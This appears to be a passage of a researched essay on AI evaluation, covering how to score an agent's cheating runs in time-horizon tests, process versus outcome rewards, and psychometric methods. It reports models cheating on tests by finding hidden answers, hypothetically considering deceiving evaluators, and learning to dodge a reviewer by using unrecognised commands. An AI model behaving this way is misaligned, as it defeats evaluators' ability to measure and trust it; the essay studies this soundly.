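Suppose Sol attempts a 20-hour task six times. It cheats in four runs, succeeds honestly in one and fails honestly in one. Its success rate is 17% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 83% if METR counts them as successes and 50% if METR discards them. If Sol cheats in all six runs, the first two rates are 0% and 100%, and the third can't be calculated because no runs remain.

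Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Cursor's audit gives a reason to doubt this, because Claude Opus 4.8 solved many tasks after Cursor blocked its access to the fixes. The estimate could also be too high, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. The estimate also partly measures obedience. METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have raised Sol's measured horizon without changing its ability.

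Counting the runs as successes equates finding the hidden answer with doing the task. It also produces a number far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few long tasks, changing a few verdicts can shift the curve substantially.

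The result then depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data from 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes, but a curve that fits well where there are plenty of tasks can still be wrong at 270 hours.

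Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes many that would have failed and makes the model look better than it is.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results. Those results came from OpenAI, so this part of the judgement was less independent than METR's own tests. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review changed no conclusions.

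METR updated its tests in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make high estimates less dependent on a few runs. The open-ended tasks bring back the problem of human agreement, because people score them by judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

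### Is a win a win?

Some people would count Sol's cheating runs as successes because the agent produced the required result. There is a good case for this view. Employers pay for working software and usually don't ask how a programmer found the solution. We call programmers resourceful when they search the web, copy code and look for the easiest route. Finding hidden source code also takes skill, and scoring it as a failure discards evidence of what the model can do.

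Judging how a model reached its result also gives more power to reviewers, who disagree with one another and may mistake an unfamiliar method for a dishonest one. In the flight-booking task that Anthropic described, the benchmark's grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 for finding a better option than the test's designers had thought of. When anyone can check a result, scoring it at least provides a clear standard.

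The case is particularly strong in cybersecurity. AISI asks models to break into simulated systems, so only the task's rules separate a skilful attack from cheating. An agent that breaks into the evaluator's server has broken the rules, but it has also shown that it can break into a server, and a real attacker would not limit itself to the machines in scope.

The reply is that an evaluation's results are useful only if they help predict how an agent will handle new problems. When an agent fixes a bug from SWE-bench, nobody needs the fix, because the project's programmers made it years ago. Sol's hidden source code existed because someone had already prepared the answer. A customer with a new problem has no such file, and so can learn little from a success that depended on one.

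Kirgis and colleagues add that two runs with the same result can carry different risks. For example, one agent answers a question honestly, while another considers deceiving the evaluators before giving the same honest answer. A grader that checks only the answer can't distinguish the two.

The argument from prediction no longer applies when people want the result itself, such as a proof of an open problem. So the disagreement is mostly about what the evaluator wants to claim.

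| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| This proof is correct | A correct proof, by any route |
| The agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before | Sound repairs made without access to the answer, including any that a faulty test rejected |
| The agent's repairs are ready to use | Repairs that pass the tests and that maintainers would accept |
| The model can't carry out a cyberattack | Any successful attack counts against the claim, even one outside the task's rules |
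| The agent stays within its instructions | Any attempt to cheat counts against the claim, even one that failed |

Sol's transcripts are strong evidence against the last claim, although METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon from them. The rough horizons are still enough to answer some questions. All three treatments give the same answer on whether Sol can complete two-hour software tasks more than half the time, as long as METR caught most of the cheating. For tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, counting the cheating runs as failures suggests that Sol would usually fail, while counting them as successes suggests the opposite. An evaluator would have to close the loopholes and rerun the long tasks to find out which is right.

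## Where does the comparison between students and AI models fail?

An evaluator who doubts one of Sol's passes can close the loophole and run the task again, and Sol won't remember its first attempt. Erlwanger couldn't retest Benny this way, because every conversation might change how Benny thought about decimals. This is one of several differences that limit what AI evaluators can learn from classroom research.

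### Running the same model again

A model starts each run with the same training and no memory of earlier runs, unless the scaffold saves notes, so an evaluator can change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) counts this as an advantage over psychology. Researchers can reorder a question's answer options and see how the same model responds, or give several models the same extra training so they start the test with similar knowledge.

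A teacher can't make a student forget a leaked answer, so they have to judge from the work, its history and a conversation with the student. Someone evaluating an AI model can rerun the task without the leak, as Cursor did, unless the model learned the answer in training.

Repeated runs are also easy to mistake for a class of students. Suppose researchers run six models 20 times each and get 120 results. If 80% of the variation in those results comes from differences between the models, they contain about as much information about models in general as

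120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 7

independent results. More runs would describe these six models more precisely but say little about a seventh. Models from one developer may also be alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and allowed for this by treating each family of related models as a unit when they calculated margins of error.

### Tools and instructions

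A student's mark can depend on whether the exam allows a calculator, but an agent's score usually depends far more on the setup around the model, such as its tools, time limit and instructions. In some of the published evaluations from which Kirgis and colleagues collected examples, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Where time limits cut runs short, small gains in efficiency changed accuracy a lot. The benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer may also each supply instructions, and these can conflict.

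Whether a limit distorts the result also depends on the claim being made. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a small budget that stops the run early makes the score too low. If the claim is only about the model with that scaffold and budget, the score is accurate, but someone with a larger budget may get a different result.

### Explanations and written reasoning

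Benny's explanation of how he converted 2/10 to 1.2 was good evidence of his method because the rule he described predicted his answers to new questions. But people explain their work from memory, and may describe it as more orderly than it was.

A model's written reasoning is more like the rough working on an exam paper. It comes before the answer and becomes part of the input for the rest of the text, so it can affect the result. But it may omit the step that mattered or include steps that had no influence. AISI's study of cheating showed that models' later accounts of what they did are also unreliable.

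An evaluator can change a number halfway through a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there, which no teacher could do with a student. If the model doesn't correct the number but still gives the same final answer, the written steps probably didn't produce that answer.

### Better learning is not better measurement

Much classroom review is meant to teach. Kristiansen and colleagues describe the teaching assistants in their experiment as coaches and the automatic system, Kattis, as a judge. Educational researchers call these roles formative assessment, which helps students learn, and summative assessment, which records what they have learned.

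A comment such as "try a negative number" can improve a student's next program even if the mark beside it is wrong, and an accurate mark without a comment may teach the student very little. The success of the students who had both assistants and Kattis is therefore not evidence that their marks were more accurate. Unlike a student, an AI model learns nothing from a review of its finished run unless its developers use the review in training, so an evaluator can't count on the review to improve the model.

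### Students practise what the grader rewards

Marking also changes how students work. *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes a software engineering course at the University of British Columbia where pairs of students kept adjusting their programs and resubmitting them, relying on the automatic grader to find their mistakes. The teachers thought these students were learning to satisfy the grader instead of learning the concepts.

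The next term, the teachers began permanently deducting half of any drop in a pair's score. A pair whose score fell from 89 to 87 could finish with at most 99.

| | Without penalty (163 pairs) | With penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions to the grader | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

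In a survey, 83 of 241 students said they had tested their own code more. But 12 groups reported stopping at 90 to 95% because they didn't want to risk a penalty, and one group said it had waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline.

The penalty may not explain the whole drop in submissions. Baniassad and colleagues compared two terms, and the teachers had also removed the marks for test coverage and a 12-hour wait between grades. The count for the first term also included every upload of code, even when a pair hadn't asked for a grade. Still, the survey answers suggest that the marking rule changed what many students practised.

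### When marks train a model

Evaluation alone does not change a model. In reinforcement learning, however, developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. They can reward only the final answer or also reward sound steps, a choice much like the one between outcome scores and process review.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained models on school mathematics problems, then trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. People then looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right.

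| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its final answers were right | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then scores from a reward model trained on human marks for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models got the answer wrong about equally often, but the one trained directly on final answers made far more hidden mistakes. The third row is surprising because that reward model's judgements agreed better with human marks for the steps than with the correctness of the final answers, even though nobody had marked the steps for it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their dataset. One plausible reason for it is that a wrong step in simple arithmetic rarely leads to the right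 number.

The rates of hidden mistakes are also uncertain because the human raters disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 22.8% if it counted when either did.

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, compared the two approaches on harder problems. This time feedback on steps gave clearly better results, including on final answers, and the best model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The researchers released 800,000 human labels for individual steps, which shows how much labour the method can involve.

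Not all developers adopted step rewards after this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek had abandoned step rewards. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check for correctness, and the model under training learned to exploit any model that scored them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training continues.

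Whether to reward models for individual steps is still an open question. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that step rewards work better for mathematics but are harder to build. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cautions that step rewards can make training unstable and the reasoning needlessly long.

A reviewer's judgement becomes weaker evidence once developers have trained a model on it. Suppose a model reviewer flags every transcript in which the agent opens an answer file with a certain command. If developers penalise those runs in training, the agent may learn to leave the file alone, or to open it with a command the reviewer doesn't recognise. The number of flags falls in both cases, so the evaluator needs a reviewer or human labels that weren't used in training to tell which happened. Students can learn a grader's habits too, but a pair of students in British Columbia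 submitted about nine times, and a model in training can make far more attempts.

### The dispute over human tests

Researchers disagree about how much AI evaluation should borrow from human testing. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, recommend psychometrics, the statistical theory behind exams such as the GRE. They object that a simple average treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead estimates the properties of each question from the pattern of answers. In one common version, the chance of a correct answer is

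P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing the answer, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. If c is 0.25 and θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 62.5%.

When a question's discrimination parameter, a, is negative, stronger test takers get it wrong more often than weaker ones, which usually points to a fault in the question. In one reading benchmark, the question with the most negative value had an annotation error. Kirgis and colleagues checked τ-Bench for the same warning sign by looking for tasks that more capable agents failed. Item response theory can also shorten tests. Zhuang and colleagues cite work in which 100 selected questions were enough to estimate models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with thousands of questions.

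Proponents argue that psychometric methods suit AI because models have similar designs and training, so their results follow common patterns. They accept that different questions are hard for people and for models, and that AI evaluation may need its own "Machine Psychometrics".

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to borrow a procedure from the social sciences instead of a test. Social scientists first turn a vague concept into an explicit definition, then design a way to measure it, and check whether the measurements support the intended use. AI researchers often skip the definition. Wallach and colleagues point out that one mathematics benchmark starts from problem-solving and another from possible contributions to research, yet people describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning.

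Sühr and colleagues argue that a test designed for people loses its meaning when a model takes it. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number although the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and calibrate questions for a particular population, so a score has its usual meaning for a new group only if the test has measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

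F is the probability distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait the test measures, and g is the group. The equation means that two test takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, even if they belong to different groups.

A model's score on a personality test can mislead. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The test reverses the scale for the second statement, so the model gets 4 and 2, an average of 3. That is close to a typical human score, but the answers contradict each other.

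Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If extra training raises a model's law score by 10 percentage points and lowers its chemistry score by 50, the model answers about 25 more questions correctly in total. But this wouldn't show that it had become more intelligent in general. Sühr and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for ranking models.

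The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wallach and colleagues oppose giving models human tests without adapting them, and Sühr and colleagues recommend the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* as a possible blueprint for AI tests. Both groups differ from Zhuang and colleagues mainly over whether models are regular enough to calibrate a test on. Many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few originals, and nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be.

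Desai and colleagues compared how 56 benchmarks ranked models, and their results give some support to both views. Rankings from benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, were often as similar as rankings from benchmarks for the same capability. One test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias tests. This suggests that models' results follow common patterns, but also that the capability labels may not describe separate abilities.

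### The same exam for students and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested measurement invariance on a chemistry test that 931 school students had taken and the mathematics section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots from three companies took each exam 20 times. For each question, the researchers compared chatbots with people who had similar scores on the rest of the exam.

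They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions, although one of the chemistry flags proved unreliable. The raw results show how large the differences could be:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6: interpreting a representation of particles | 92% | 48% |
| 14: calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 83% | 46% |
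| 16: following a solution's concentration through several changes | 43% | 92% |
| 17: applying conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |

A chatbot and a student with the same total can therefore have very different strengths, which supports the argument of Sühr and colleagues. This also complicates a method for finding leaked answers. Zhuang and colleagues suggest checking test takers who do well on hard questions and badly on easy ones. If the difficulty ratings came from students, a chatbot that failed question 6 and passed question 17 would look suspicious even if it had never seen the answers, so the ratings need to come from models.

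The six chatbots are a small sample, and the newer ones may have seen the questions in training. The researchers also asked the chatbots only for a list of final answers, so the study gives no evidence about inspecting their work.

### Which classroom lessons carry over?

| Lesson from the classroom | Does it apply to AI models? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change a question if a known mistake leads to the right answer | Yes | The fault is in the question, whoever answers it |
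| Use randomised tests to catch programs that list the expected answers | Yes | Such a program fails on new inputs, whoever wrote it |
| Have people mark independently and measure their agreement | Yes | The reviewers are people in both cases |
| About one in nine correct short answers came from a student without understanding | Needs new evidence | The rate depends on the questions and on who answers them |
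| Follow-up questions reveal misunderstanding | Needs new evidence | A model may fail on different questions from a student with the same gap |
| Sudden changes in style or very fast work deserve a closer look | Needs new evidence | Honest models can work fast and vary their style |
| Authors who can't explain their work probably didn't write it | No | A model can often explain a fix that it copied or memorised |
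| Students do better with both human and automatic feedback | No | This concerns help during the work, not the accuracy of marks |

No published study appears to have tested such a transfer directly, by inspecting students' and models' work in the same way and comparing how much the marks improved. Zeinfeld and colleagues came closest, but they compared exam questions. *LLMs as Math Examinees*, a conference abstract from April 2026, announces a similar analysis of 300 models on an international school mathematics test.

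Researchers could test this directly by giving students and models the subquestions that Yasuda and colleagues wrote for the physics inventory. They would withdraw credit for an inventory question when a student or model missed one of its subquestions, then check whether the corrected scores predicted results on new physics problems better than the original scores did. If the correction improved prediction for students but not for models, evaluators would need a different way to find false passes by models.
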